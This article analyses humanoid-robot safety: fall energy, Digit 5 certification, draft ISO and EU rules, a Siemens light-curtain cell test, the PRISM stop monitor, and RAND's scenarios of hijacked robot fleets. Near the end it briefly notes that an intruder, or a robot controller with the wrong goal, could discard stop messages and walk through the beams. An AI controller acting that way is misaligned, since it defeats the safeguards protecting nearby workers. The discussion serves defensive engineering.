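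Brooks worries about the robot's legs as well as its weight. Most humanoids stay upright by using strong motors to correct each wobble. If a correction fails, the legs still have the energy the motors put into them and can swing into anyone nearby. A reader of the essay suggested cutting the motors as soon as the robot senses a fall. Brooks replied that this doesn't remove the danger, because by then the limbs are already moving fast.

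Brooks, who once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. The distance is reasonable for Digit 5. Its hands can reach 2.2 metres above the floor, so if it fell flat with its arms out, it would cover about that distance from its feet. That leaves 80 centimetres for a stumble.

### Wheels, controlled collapse and lighter bodies

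Some companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that the robot "will not fall". That is too strong, because any tall machine can tip if it brakes hard enough. A wheeled robot starts to tip when its braking exceeds:

a = g × b / h

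Here b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. If b is 30 centimetres and h is 40, the robot tips only if it slows by more than 7.4 metres per second each second, which is as hard as a car brakes in an emergency. If the centre of mass is 90 centimetres up, the limit drops to 3.3. Holding a heavy box at the end of the arms moves the centre of mass forwards and lowers the limit further. But the wheeled robot stays upright when the power fails, so an ordinary stop is safe again. It also can't climb stairs, which limits where it can roam and may be a drawback or a benefit depending on the job.

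Cobot, another Californian company, also puts its robots on wheels and limits their speed and grip. Its founder, Brad Porter, used to work on Amazon's robots. He argued in Mint that robots that push hospital carts at walking pace don't need to carry much energy.

Neura Robotics, a German company, keeps the legs on its 80-kilogram humanoid but plans how it will fall. Its founder says that if a knee stops responding, the robot will try to recover its balance and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. A collapse straight down releases the same energy as a fall sideways but covers less floor, and the bending joints can absorb some of the energy. The design helps most when one part fails. If the whole robot loses power, it has to fold correctly without help from its motors, and Mint reports no tests of that.

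A robot can also sit down before anything goes wrong. If Digit 5 lowered its centre of mass from 90 to 45 centimetres, a fall would release half as much energy.

Another suggestion under Brooks's essay was to build the robot from carbon fibre and pad it. Halving the mass halves the energy of a fall, but a full-size robot would have to weigh less than 600 grams to meet the mower's limit of 5 joules. A humanoid may not need a limit that strict, but the comparison shows that making a useful robot of human height lighter isn't enough to make it harmless. Padding reduces the force by spreading the impact over a longer distance. If the robot's full 1,150 joules went into ten centimetres of padding instead of two, the average force would fall from about 57,000 newtons to about 11,000, which could still kill someone.

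Reese, who also leads the international project to write a safety standard for balancing robots, accepts that these robots will fall. He told the Seoul conference that the task is to keep people from getting hurt when they do. So far, Agility has relied only on the barrier for this at customers' sites.

### Agility's plan for leaving the cell

Reese described a sequence from closed cells to "cooperative" operation and then to close interaction. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, distinguished cooperative robots from collaborative ones at a trade show that Tech Briefs (2025) covered. A cooperative robot can share a space with people but doesn't handle the same objects. A collaborative robot can hold one end of a part while a person holds the other. Wise said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids at the time. Axios' *Why robots need fences* reported the same month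 that she thought trials had to stay inside cages until that changed.

After factories and warehouses, Agility wants to move into the back rooms of shops and hospitals, where trained employees work, then into places where robots meet the public, and finally into homes. This order makes sense because a factory can control who comes in and train them. Agility's co-founder, Jonathan Hurst, told Stacker that homes are more than ten years away.

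Wise also explained why builders can't simply copy the rules for wheeled warehouse robots. Those robots stay safe by keeping their distance from everything and stopping when a person comes too close. A humanoid has to touch things to be useful, so its software must distinguish the box it should pick up from a person standing behind the box, rather than stop for every nearby object.

Agility's Digit 5 detects people with several sensors and trained software, and uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller triggers a response if someone comes too close. The robot can stand still to let a person pass, step back or, if the person is very close, squat. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told TecnoAndroid (*Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*) that the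 response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. He declined to name the sensors, saying only that they were several vision-based types.

Squatting takes time, so Digit 5 has to detect people well before they reach it. Suppose it needs 0.3 seconds to recognise a person and two seconds to sit, and the person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 3.7 metres in that time. If Digit could fall on anyone within 2.2 metres and must be sitting before they get that close, it has to recognise them 5.9 metres away. Someone who steps out from behind a rack three metres away would be within falling distance half a second later.

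External sensors can help here because a ceiling camera can see behind the rack. Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controllers, to connect Digit 5 to sensors around the building. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) also describes a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately. It is an emergency stop rather than a dead-man switch, because the robot keeps working when nobody is holding the pendant.

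The harder problem is a detector that works as designed and still misses someone. Performance levels do not measure this kind of error, such as a camera overlooking a person crouching behind a pallet. If people come close to a robot ten times an hour and the designer wants fewer than one miss in a million hours, the detector must miss fewer than one approach in ten million. Agility says it must measure how well its detection works and keep checking after the robots go into service, but it gives no rate. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), another Forbes article, summarises Erikk Cass's view that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from rare failures. Cass works for iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers and so has an interest in the matter. Koetsier adds that people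 can learn nothing about such failures from a polished demonstration.

Removing the cage also changes what a hacker could do. A strong enough cage contains the robot whatever its software commands. Without the cage, people's safety depends on the detector, the safety controller and the software that keeps the robot balanced while it stops. The safety controller can't safely cut the power to a hijacked robot standing beside someone, because the robot might fall on them.

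Keeping these systems separate from the task software is also harder than in a fenced cell. Amit Goel of the chip maker NVIDIA, whose computer runs Digit 5's person detection, told Mint that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". This communication lets the robot keep working when a person is nearby but not in danger. However, an intruder could falsify any message from the task computer to the safety system, so the safety system must be able to protect people without relying on those messages.

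### What outside bodies have checked

Agility has announced more than outside bodies have certified. In the McKinsey interview, the company claimed to have solved cooperative safety. But Velagapudi said in September 2026 that the company was still building its safety file, and according to the release from NVIDIA (2026), an independent body had yet to grant final certification.

| What | Who has checked it | Status |
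|---|---|---|
| Safety controller in the current Digit | Agility | Company claims level d |
| Current Digit at one customer site | An "OSHA-recognised" body | Agility reports a passed inspection |
| NVIDIA's laboratory for robot safety | ANAB, a US accreditation body | Accredited to inspect robots' AI systems |
| NVIDIA's Thor chip and basic safety software | TÜV SÜD, a German testing company | Inspected against a standard for cars |
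| NVIDIA's industrial computer and full safety software | TÜV Rheinland, another German testing company | Inspection for readiness under way |
| Digit 5 as a whole | Nobody yet | Agility expects a CE mark |

The inspection of the current Digit is the closest thing to independent approval, but there is little public evidence for it. Deploid lists a headline about an "OSHA-Recognized Safety Approval", and Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a vendor's blog, mentions a successful field inspection at one working site. OSHA does not approve robots, but it recognises private laboratories that test equipment, so the headline probably refers to one of these. In any case, an inspection at one site would cover a robot behind a barrier.

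Accreditation means that ANAB considers NVIDIA's laboratory competent and impartial enough to inspect such systems, not that Digit has passed. A certified chip doesn't make a robot safe, because the danger of a fall depends on the robot's legs, its load and the people nearby. A CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law, which requires special assessment procedures only for listed categories of machinery.

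Agility's schedule has already slipped. In November 2025, OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reported that the company aimed for full commercial availability in early 2027. techAU now gives the first half of 2027 for early access and the end of 2027 for general sale. In a comment under Brooks's essay, someone who appears to speak for Agility had called 24 months "a conservative timeline" for leaving the cell. Brooks replied that every timeline seems conservative until it proves too short.

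### The standard that doesn't exist yet

No published international standard covers a balancing robot in a factory. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, which carries the proposal for a new one, explains how such robots fall between the existing standards:

- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks that come from moving around.
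- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts, but excludes robots that have to balance.
- ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), will cover robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's remote control, although they can do the same harm if they fall.

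Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2, which the committee has yet to write, will cover its installation for a particular job. The equivalent second part for ordinary industrial robots covers fences, gates and the layout of the cell, so a factory that wants to know how far a walking robot should stay from a barrier may have to wait for Part 2.

Part 1 is at the committee draft stage, when national committees comment on the text. Later drafts go to ISO's wider membership for a vote before publication. Mint reports that ISO's experts expect to publish by mid-2028. Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale about six months before that.

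Companies that will have to follow the rules are helping to write them. Tech Briefs names Reese of Agility, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Carole Franklin of the trade body A3 as leaders of the US delegation. This is normal for technical standards, and few other people have watched humanoids work for thousands of hours. But makers who have promised customers a robot without a cage have a reason to prefer rules that allow it. Agility is also developing a certification scheme for insurers, who have the opposite incentive because they pay when a robot injures someone.

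### What EU law will require

European law already has rules for machines that drive or walk by themselves, in Annex III of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The rules cover "autonomous mobile machinery", which the regulation defines as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work in its travel and work area without an operator's constant involvement.

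Section 3.3.3 gives the maker two ways to protect people from such a machine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must meet "one or both where necessary according to the risk assessment", so either can be enough on its own. But if the risk assessment shows that detection alone leaves too much danger, for example because the robot could fall on someone before it had time to sit, the robot needs the enclosure as well.

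The section doesn't mention falls, but two other passages could matter for a walking robot. Section 3.4.1 requires that uncontrolled swaying of a moving machine's centre of gravity must not affect its stability. Section 4.1.2.1 requires machines that lift loads to remain stable even during foreseeable component failures. A humanoid that lifts a bin onto a shelf changes the level of the load, which fits the regulation's definition of lifting. It isn't yet clear whether the authorities will apply Section 4.1.2.1 to humanoids. If they do, a maker would have to show that the robot stays stable when a motor fails, and a planned collapse might not be enough.

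Where a supervisory function is relevant, section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These controls must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and work area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. The limits would restrict an intruder who took over the supervisor's link, if the robot itself enforced them. Another passage requires an autonomous machine's control system to carry out its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor sends orders.

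If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. This resembles a dead-man switch, but it checks the connection rather than the supervisor's attention. The regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor may look away while the robot keeps working. A walking robot would need time to sit or steady itself before it stopped operating.

Section 1.1.9, on tampering, requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Like a checksum of the safety settings, such a log shows a change only afterwards. Of the two requirements, only protecting the software could stop a hijacker. The regulation leaves the method to the maker, who could use a hardwired boundary.

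Agility will have to meet these requirements for Digit 5 in Europe before ISO 25785-1 exists. With no harmonised standard to follow, it must show for itself that person detection, the safety controller and the robot's ability to sit down give enough protection. A customer who keeps the robot in an enclosed zone can show this more easily, because a strong enough wall protects people even when the robot fails to detect them or falls over.

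## A walking robot in a cell guarded by a light curtain

Even a walled cell needs openings for parts and workers. Siemens engineers left one side of a test cell open and put a light curtain across it. Inside, a G1 humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The cell measured 3 by 1.5 metres, and the conveyor closed off most of its edge.

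In their August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues built this cell from certified industrial parts to see how far established machine safety methods work for a robot that has to balance. Those methods cover everything until the stop command leaves the safety controller, but not what the robot does next, because they assume a fail-passive machine, one that is safe once its power is off. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

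### From a broken beam to a standing robot

A light curtain has two posts, one that sends a row of infrared beams and one that receives them. While all the beams arrive, two outputs on the receiver carry a voltage. A leg or hand that blocks a beam switches the outputs off, and a fault inside the curtain switches off at least one of them. When a person steps through, the stop signal travels along this chain:

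1. The curtain's outputs switch off.
2. An input module filters the signal and passes it to the safety controller.
3. The controller's safety program, which runs in repeated cycles, reads the change and issues a stop.
4. A radio link carries the stop to the robot as a safety message.
5. A program on the robot's own Linux computer receives the message and commands the balancing software to halt.
6. The balancing software brings the robot to a stand and keeps it upright.

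The robot then stays where it is until someone has cleared the curtain and acknowledged the stop at a control panel. Pressing the emergency-stop button starts the same sequence, as does the robot walking through the beams. A lidar on the robot also makes it stop for obstacles, but nobody has established how reliably, so Ding and colleagues leave it out of their safety argument.

They label each delay as specified in a data sheet, configured by the engineers, or measured in the cell:

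| Stage | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain responds | 11 ms | Specified |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms | Measured |
| Robot's program receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot reaches a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | Measured on video |
| Total, by addition | 365–1,120 ms | |

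Most of the delay comes from the robot's legs. Everything up to the arrival of the radio message takes at most a tenth of a second, so a faster curtain would make almost no difference. The study doesn't say how many stops the video figures cover. The engineers planned 20 to 30 trials for each kind of interruption, including people breaking the beam while the robot walks, picks and drops, but they report outcomes only for a lost radio link.

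### When the radio link fails

The radio link uses the PROFIsafe protocol, which treats the network as a "black channel": engineers assume nothing about the radios, cables and switches, and have every message checked at both ends. PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* lists four checks. A running number reveals messages that are missing or out of order. A codename shared by sender and receiver reveals a message that reached the wrong device, and a checksum reveals a damaged one. A watchdog timer detects messages that arrive late or not at all. Although a single alternating bit would basically have been enough, the running number has 24 bits because some network switches store messages and might release an old one later.

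These checks let ordinary network equipment carry safety messages for functions up to performance level e, according to the *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) from PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the industry body behind the protocol. The guide permits radio only if the link is secure and reliable enough to avoid false stops. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often their link causes false stops or how many lost messages it can tolerate.

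Phoenix Contact's *Black channel principle* explains that if the checks find an error the system can't tolerate, the safety controller uses zero in place of the missing data. As long as zero means "stop", a dead link has the same effect as a cut wire in a gate circuit. Opening the contactors can stop an arm, but the G1 has to stand still, so it needs working software when something else has already failed.

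The watchdog in the Siemens cell has a timeout of 192 milliseconds. Messages take at most 39 milliseconds, which leaves about 150 for delays and losses. The engineers could choose such a short timeout partly because the robot never leaves the range of one radio access point. A robot that roamed through a building would need a longer timeout because it would have to switch between access points. Keeping the robot in a small area also shortens the time it can move without a working link.

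To test the watchdog, the engineers switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and halted the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 tests, the G1 came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The watchdog time and the stopping time add up to at most 1.19 seconds, so the slowest test took about a tenth of a second longer than expected, though Ding and colleagues say the results match that sum.

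Twelve successes also leave a lot of uncertainty. A robot that fell in 22% of such stops would have a 5% chance of passing all 12 tests. Every test interrupted the messages before they reached the robot's program, and none involved a crash of the robot's own computer. That computer runs both the program and the balancing software, so one fault could disable both.

### Why nobody can grade the robot's reaction

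The reliability figures in the study come from a different machine, the Siemens emergency-stop circuit in the earlier example, in which two contactors cut the power. Ding and colleagues use it as a reference because its safety function has the same three parts as theirs: detection, evaluation and reaction. The table gives dangerous failures per billion hours under two standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, the second of which grades functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). The last column covers the humanoid cell for comparison.

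| Part | Reference, ISO 13849-1 | Reference, IEC 62061 | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 (button) | 0.1 | 31 (light curtain) |
| Evaluation | 5.0 (controller) | 5.0 | Not yet calculated |
| Reaction | 1.45 (two contactors) | 7.3 | No figure exists |
| Total | 7.4 | 12.4 | No figure exists |

The total under IEC 62061 meets SIL 3, but the figure for the same contactors is five times worse than under ISO 13849-1, so the results depend on the calculation method as well as the parts.

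The light curtain's figure of 31 per billion hours comes from its data sheet, SICK's *C2C-SA10530A10000* (2025). That rate would be low enough for level e, but SICK rates the curtain only at level c. It is a Type 2 device with a single, periodically tested channel, and SICK says elsewhere that the product standard permits Type 2 curtains only up to level c. Ding and colleagues describe their detection and evaluation chain as capable of level e, but the curtain they list limits the light-curtain stop to level c. The curtain would be easy to replace, because SICK sells a similar one certified for level e.

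The reaction has no such remedy. To grade a contactor, its maker switches many samples on and off until a tenth of them have failed. If B is the number of operations after which 10% have failed dangerously and n is the number of operations a year, the average time to a dangerous failure is:

time = B / (0.1 × n)

A contactor with a B of one million that switches ten times a day would run for about 2,700 years on average before failing dangerously, which is a rate of 42 dangerous failures per billion hours. A monitored pair, as in the gate circuit, has an even lower rate. The method works because contactors wear out in much the same way wherever they are used, and because an open contactor needs no power or software to stay open.

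A balancing robot has neither property. Whether it stops safely depends on its posture, speed, load and the floor. Ding and colleagues point out that stopping harder isn't always safer, because an abrupt halt can push the robot beyond what its balancing software can correct. The difficulty also changes within each step. With both feet on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can stop quickly. With one foot in the air, its weight is already moving past the other foot, so it usually has to complete the step before it can stop.

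The foot has to land near what researchers call the capture point, where the robot can come to rest. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a weight on a massless leg, that point lies ahead of the centre of mass by:

distance = v × √(h/g)

Here v is the robot's speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 70 centimetres, the foot has to land 13 centimetres ahead at half a metre per second and 27 centimetres ahead at one metre per second. If the leg can't reach that far in time, the robot needs several steps to stop. A person, a dropped part or the conveyor may also block the foot.

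Once the robot is standing, the balancing software has to keep it upright. A failed sensor, a software fault, a motor at its limit or a hard push can make it fall. No standard gives a method for calculating a failure rate from these possibilities. The halt is closer to stop Category 2, because the robot keeps balancing under power, though Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to Category 1.

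Cutting the power instead would give the reaction a safety grade, because contactors have one, but the robot would fall. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, says in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may do more harm than the original danger. He also calls light curtains impractical for robots that move around a whole building. His company sells controllers for such robots, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to a robot that works in one fixed cell.

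### How far away the curtain must be

ISO 13855 sets the distance between a protective device and a hazard, so that the machine has stopped before a person can reach it. Ding and colleagues use this formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from breaking the beam to the end of the dangerous movement, and C allows for how far a hand can push through before it breaks a beam. The term C comes from the 2010 edition. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced that edition in November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new version:

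S = K × T + D + Z

D, written D_DS in the standard, replaces C. Controls, Drives & Automation explains that D also accounts for reaching over and under the beams. Z is a margin for things like measurement errors and weakening brakes.

For K, the standard uses 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for a walking person. Pilz explains that the lower value may replace the higher one if the result with 2,000 exceeds 500 millimetres, as it does here. The older rule for C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the smallest object, in millimetres, that the curtain reliably detects. SICK gives 30 millimetres, so C is 128. With the longest times in the study and no extra margin, the distance is:

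S = 1,600 × 1.12 + 128 = 1,920 millimetres

This assumes that the radio message arrives on time. If the link fails just as somebody breaks the beam, the robot keeps moving until the watchdog timer expires. Replacing the 39 milliseconds of radio delay with the full 192-millisecond watchdog time raises T to 1.27 seconds and S to about 2,165 millimetres, which is the distance a builder should use. Ding and colleagues call the watchdog time the upper limit on the radio delay, but they leave it out of their worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds.

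The required distance is large for such a small cell. If the cell were open on a long side, with the curtain right at the edge, no point inside would be far enough away, because the cell is only 1.5 metres deep. If it were open on a short side, the robot would have to stay in the 84 centimetres farthest from the curtain. Ding and colleagues mention an offset in the curtain's position but give no final figure for S. The robot needs more floor space because it stops slowly. With the same curtain, an industrial arm that stopped within 0.3 seconds would need only 61 centimetres.

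The new edition could also increase the distance because an adult can lean over the curtain's field, which is only 1.05 metres high. A taller curtain would reduce that problem.

T is itself uncertain. Pilz says that engineers who measure it use the highest of ten measurements. That is reasonable for an arm whose brakes work the same way each time. But suppose a walking robot takes longest to stop only when the signal arrives during a particular tenth of its stride. Ten stops at random moments would have a 35% chance of missing that tenth, so the engineers would have to time their test stops to the robot's steps.

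All this treats the robot as if it stayed in place, whereas it might be walking towards the person. The 2024 edition adds a term for a hazard that moves. If the robot starts at speed v and slows evenly to a stop during the last t seconds of T, the term becomes:

extra distance = v × (T − t/2)

At half a metre per second, with T at 1.27 seconds and t at one second, it adds 39 centimetres and brings the total to about 2.55 metres. Ding and colleagues limit this problem by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks to. Those restrictions help protect a person who walks in during normal operation, but a navigation fault could still turn the robot towards the curtain.

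### How far the robot gets past the beam

The standard is meant to protect a person entering the cell, but the same times can be used to work out how far a robot walking out travels after it breaks the beam. The table below gives these distances, which are calculated rather than measured. Both walking speeds are assumptions because the study doesn't give the robot's speed. The calculation allows the full second for the stop.

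| Walking speed | Slows evenly, link works | Slows evenly, link lost | Full speed until the last moment, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.39 m | 0.64 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.62 m | 0.77 m | 1.27 m |

Ding and colleagues give a more cautious formula. It multiplies the robot's speed by the whole response time, including braking, and then adds a braking distance, so it counts the braking period twice. For a robot that is moving at one metre per second and slows evenly to a stop over one second, with a working link, the formula gives 1.62 metres.

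A strip of floor about 1.3 metres wide outside the curtain would therefore have to stay empty if the robot could walk at one metre per second. If the robot might also topple outwards as it stops, the strip has to be wider by roughly the robot's height. ISO 13855 does not cover toppling, because it excludes risks from "gravity falls". A builder who calculated only the distance needed to protect people entering the cell could put a desk or a walkway right beside the curtain, within the robot's reach.

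Walking more slowly shortens both the distance the robot covers before it reacts and the step it needs to regain its balance. At half a metre per second, though, the G1 would take six seconds to walk the length of the cell instead of three.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot could avoid some bad stops if it could tell in advance which postures it can safely stop from. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, describes PRISM, a method that trains a neural network to estimate this. The work also uses a G1 that takes an object from a conveyor, walks and puts it down.

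The stop itself is a separate control program that tries to bring the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground. For any state x of the robot, such as a certain posture and speed at a certain place, the network estimates:

V(x) = probability that the robot reaches the standing posture in time, without falling or hitting anything, if the stop begins in state x

If the estimated chance is too low, the monitor can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer stop.

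Engineers can't train such a monitor by making a real robot fall thousands of times. PRISM instead copies states from the robot's normal work into a simulator, starts the stop there and records whether it succeeds. Each trial gives only a yes or a no, but the network can still learn a probability. If stops from similar states succeed with probability p and the network predicts q, its average penalty in training is:

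penalty = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest when q equals p. A network trained on 90 successes and 10 failures from similar states therefore minimizes the penalty by predicting 90%.

Most states are easy to judge, so sampling them evenly wastes simulations. PRISM starts with three runs of the task and adds three more in each round. After each round, it finds the kinds of state where the network's predictions were worst and samples those more densely. The table shows how many safe and unsafe states each version recognised, compared with even sampling.

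| Data | Sampling | Runs | Simulated stops | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulated runs | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Simulated runs | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Real runs | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real runs | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Real runs | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |

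In simulation, PRISM was almost as accurate as even sampling while using about 40% fewer simulated stops. On five real runs, it missed 5.9% of unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 30% of safe ones. Five runs are too few to tell whether its small lead in recognising unsafe states is due to chance.

The robot's movements were real, but the engineers projected its surroundings with an augmented-reality headset, and the simulator calculated whether a stop from each recorded state would have succeeded. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the network agrees with the simulator, not how often the physical robot would have fallen or hit something.

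For a cell, the share of unsafe states matters more than the monitor's accuracy. With even sampling, about 28% of the states in simulated runs and 35% of those in real runs were unsafe to stop from. In most of the unsafe cases in the simulated task, the robot's legs stood still but its upper body hit something during the stop, because the stopping program had no information about the surroundings. The 12 tests in the Siemens cell don't contradict this, since the engineers reported that the robot stayed upright and gave no count of arm collisions.

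The risky states were concentrated where the robot picked up the object and put it down. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever it approached such a state would keep it from doing its job. Sun and colleagues instead suggest a recovery program that first moves the robot to a state from which it can safely stop, for example by pulling its arm back from the conveyor. But the robot then takes longer to stop after the beam is broken, so the curtain has to be further away, and an extra half-second adds 80 centimetres to S.

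### Why a learned probability is not a guarantee

SIL 2 allows a monitor that assesses a working robot all day at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2 because a cautious setting recognised more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. But SIL 2 lets a safety function fail in up to 1 of 100 cases only if the function is expected to be needed no more than once a year.

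The monitor's most cautious setting missed 0.62% of unsafe states and would have stopped the robot needlessly in 38% of safe ones. If the robot got into danger once an hour and each miss counted as a dangerous failure, the monitor would fail 0.0062 times an hour, which is 6,200 times the limit. The 99% figure comes from simulation; on real runs, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states.

The network's output isn't quite a probability either. Sun and colleagues give rare outcomes extra weight in training, which shifts the best prediction away from p. If failures count 2.6 times as much as successes, the network's best prediction is 78% for a state from which 90% of stops succeed. Their test of different thresholds suggests that the monitor is also poorly calibrated in another way. They describe the outcome of a stop from a given state as nearly always the same in simulation. If so, a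 well-calibrated monitor would give most states scores near 0 or 1. But moving the threshold from 0.47 to 0.57 changed the share of safe states that the monitor recognised from 62% to 99%, so more than a third of them had scores in that range.

The surroundings can also change after training. When the engineers increased the floor friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it braked, so it was more likely to tip over. Changes to the joints and motors made little difference. A factory that laid rubber mats to stop people slipping could therefore cause the monitor to miss more unsafe states, without any change to the robot.

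A certified relay can fail too, but its maker knows how it fails and the circuit can check for those failures. A neural network may misjudge the same posture in the same way every time, so running a second copy of it doesn't help. Three of the Siemens engineers worked on both studies, and the later one reaches the sounder conclusion. Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but can't by itself support a certified failure rate. PRISM still helps the builder of a cell by showing which movements to redesign before anyone relies on the stop.

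### The cell and the four claims

The cell's strongest claim is that people cannot be inside while the robot moves dangerously. If the curtain is far enough away, the robot should have stopped before someone walking in reaches it. But the formula doesn't account for running, and a person running at three metres per second would cover 3.4 metres during the slowest stop, more than the length of the cell. Like a gate switch, the curtain can't detect someone who is already inside when a colleague restarts the robot, so ISO 13855 requires extra protection wherever a whole person fits inside. In such a small cell, a reset panel with a full view of the floor and out of reach from inside would provide much of this protection.

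The 12 successful tests give some support to the claim that stopping leaves the robot harmless, but the claim holds only while the robot keeps its balance, so nobody should treat a standing G1 like a robot arm with its brakes on. Before a technician works beside it, the robot should sit down or hang from a hoist, and then someone can lock out its power.

The robot may still be able to leave the cell. A light beam can't block it, so even a perfect stop begins after part of the robot is outside. The conveyor forms a partial barrier on the other sides, but Ding and colleagues don't report whether it would hold a robot that pushed against it or climbed it.

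The robot's own computer can block the stop. The curtain and the safety controller are separate from the robot's software, but the program that receives the stop runs on the same ordinary computer as the balancing software. An intruder who controlled that computer could discard every stop message and walk the robot through the beams. A robot controller with the wrong goal could do the same if it could alter the receiving program. The safety controller would still detect the crossing and send a stop, but the stop would have no effect. PROFIsafe's checksum wouldn't help, because it only detects damaged messages and the receiving program would be discarding valid ones.

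Ding and colleagues plan to move the receiving program to a safety-rated computer on the robot. The message would then be harder to block, but the balancing software would still have to act on it.

A builder could add a contactor to the robot's battery, operated by a separate receiver that the robot's computer can't control. The safety controller would first send the ordinary stop. If an independent sensor still detected movement after about 1.3 seconds, the contactor would open and the robot would fall. Engineers could grade the contactor and its circuit in the usual way, but they couldn't grade the harm from the fall that way, so people would have to stay clear of anywhere the robot could fall. An overhead rail with a line strong enough to hold the robot would remove most of that danger and make the robot nearly fail-passive again. The rail would also limit where the robot could walk, but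 that matters little in a cell of 3 metres by 1.5 metres.

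## RAND's proposal to limit what robots are able to do

In the Siemens cell, an intruder who controlled the robot's computer could make it ignore the order to stop. One answer is to build robots that could do little harm even then. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach for civilian robots in general. Their paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, examines what an enemy could do in the United States by taking over robots that people there had already bought.

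### Mobility, hands and onboard computing

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A robot that lacks one of the three is much less useful to a hijacker. A self-driving car can crash into a building but can't turn a valve inside it. An arm bolted to a bench can only turn valves within its reach. A humanoid that relies on a distant computer loses most of its skill when someone cuts the connection. A robot with all three could walk to a place it had never seen, work out what to do there and carry on without a connection.

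Having many robots makes this worse, because robots of the same model usually run the same software and one hack or malicious update could compromise many of them at once. Random faults rarely affect even two robots in the same minute, but an attacker who finds a shared flaw can use the whole fleet at a time of their choosing.

Vermeer and colleagues base their argument on scenarios but don't estimate how likely any of them is. In the worst scenario, attackers use hijacked machines against the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads and railways that lead there. Most of those machines are vehicles and drones, which have no hands, so the scenario supports the worry about the number of robots better than the worry about robots that combine all three abilities. The same is true of their projection that robots will vastly outnumber the federal workforce, because it adds up mobile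 robots, self-driving vehicles and drones without showing how many will have all three abilities.

### Flaws that opened many robots at once

In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in four Unitree models, including the G1, the humanoid in the Siemens cell. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an infected robot could find others nearby by radio and infect them without human help. An attacker could also block the usual remedy by stopping the owner from installing new firmware, the software built into the robot. The researchers published only a demonstration that restarts a robot, and IEEE Spectrum reports no outbreak. Later that month Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

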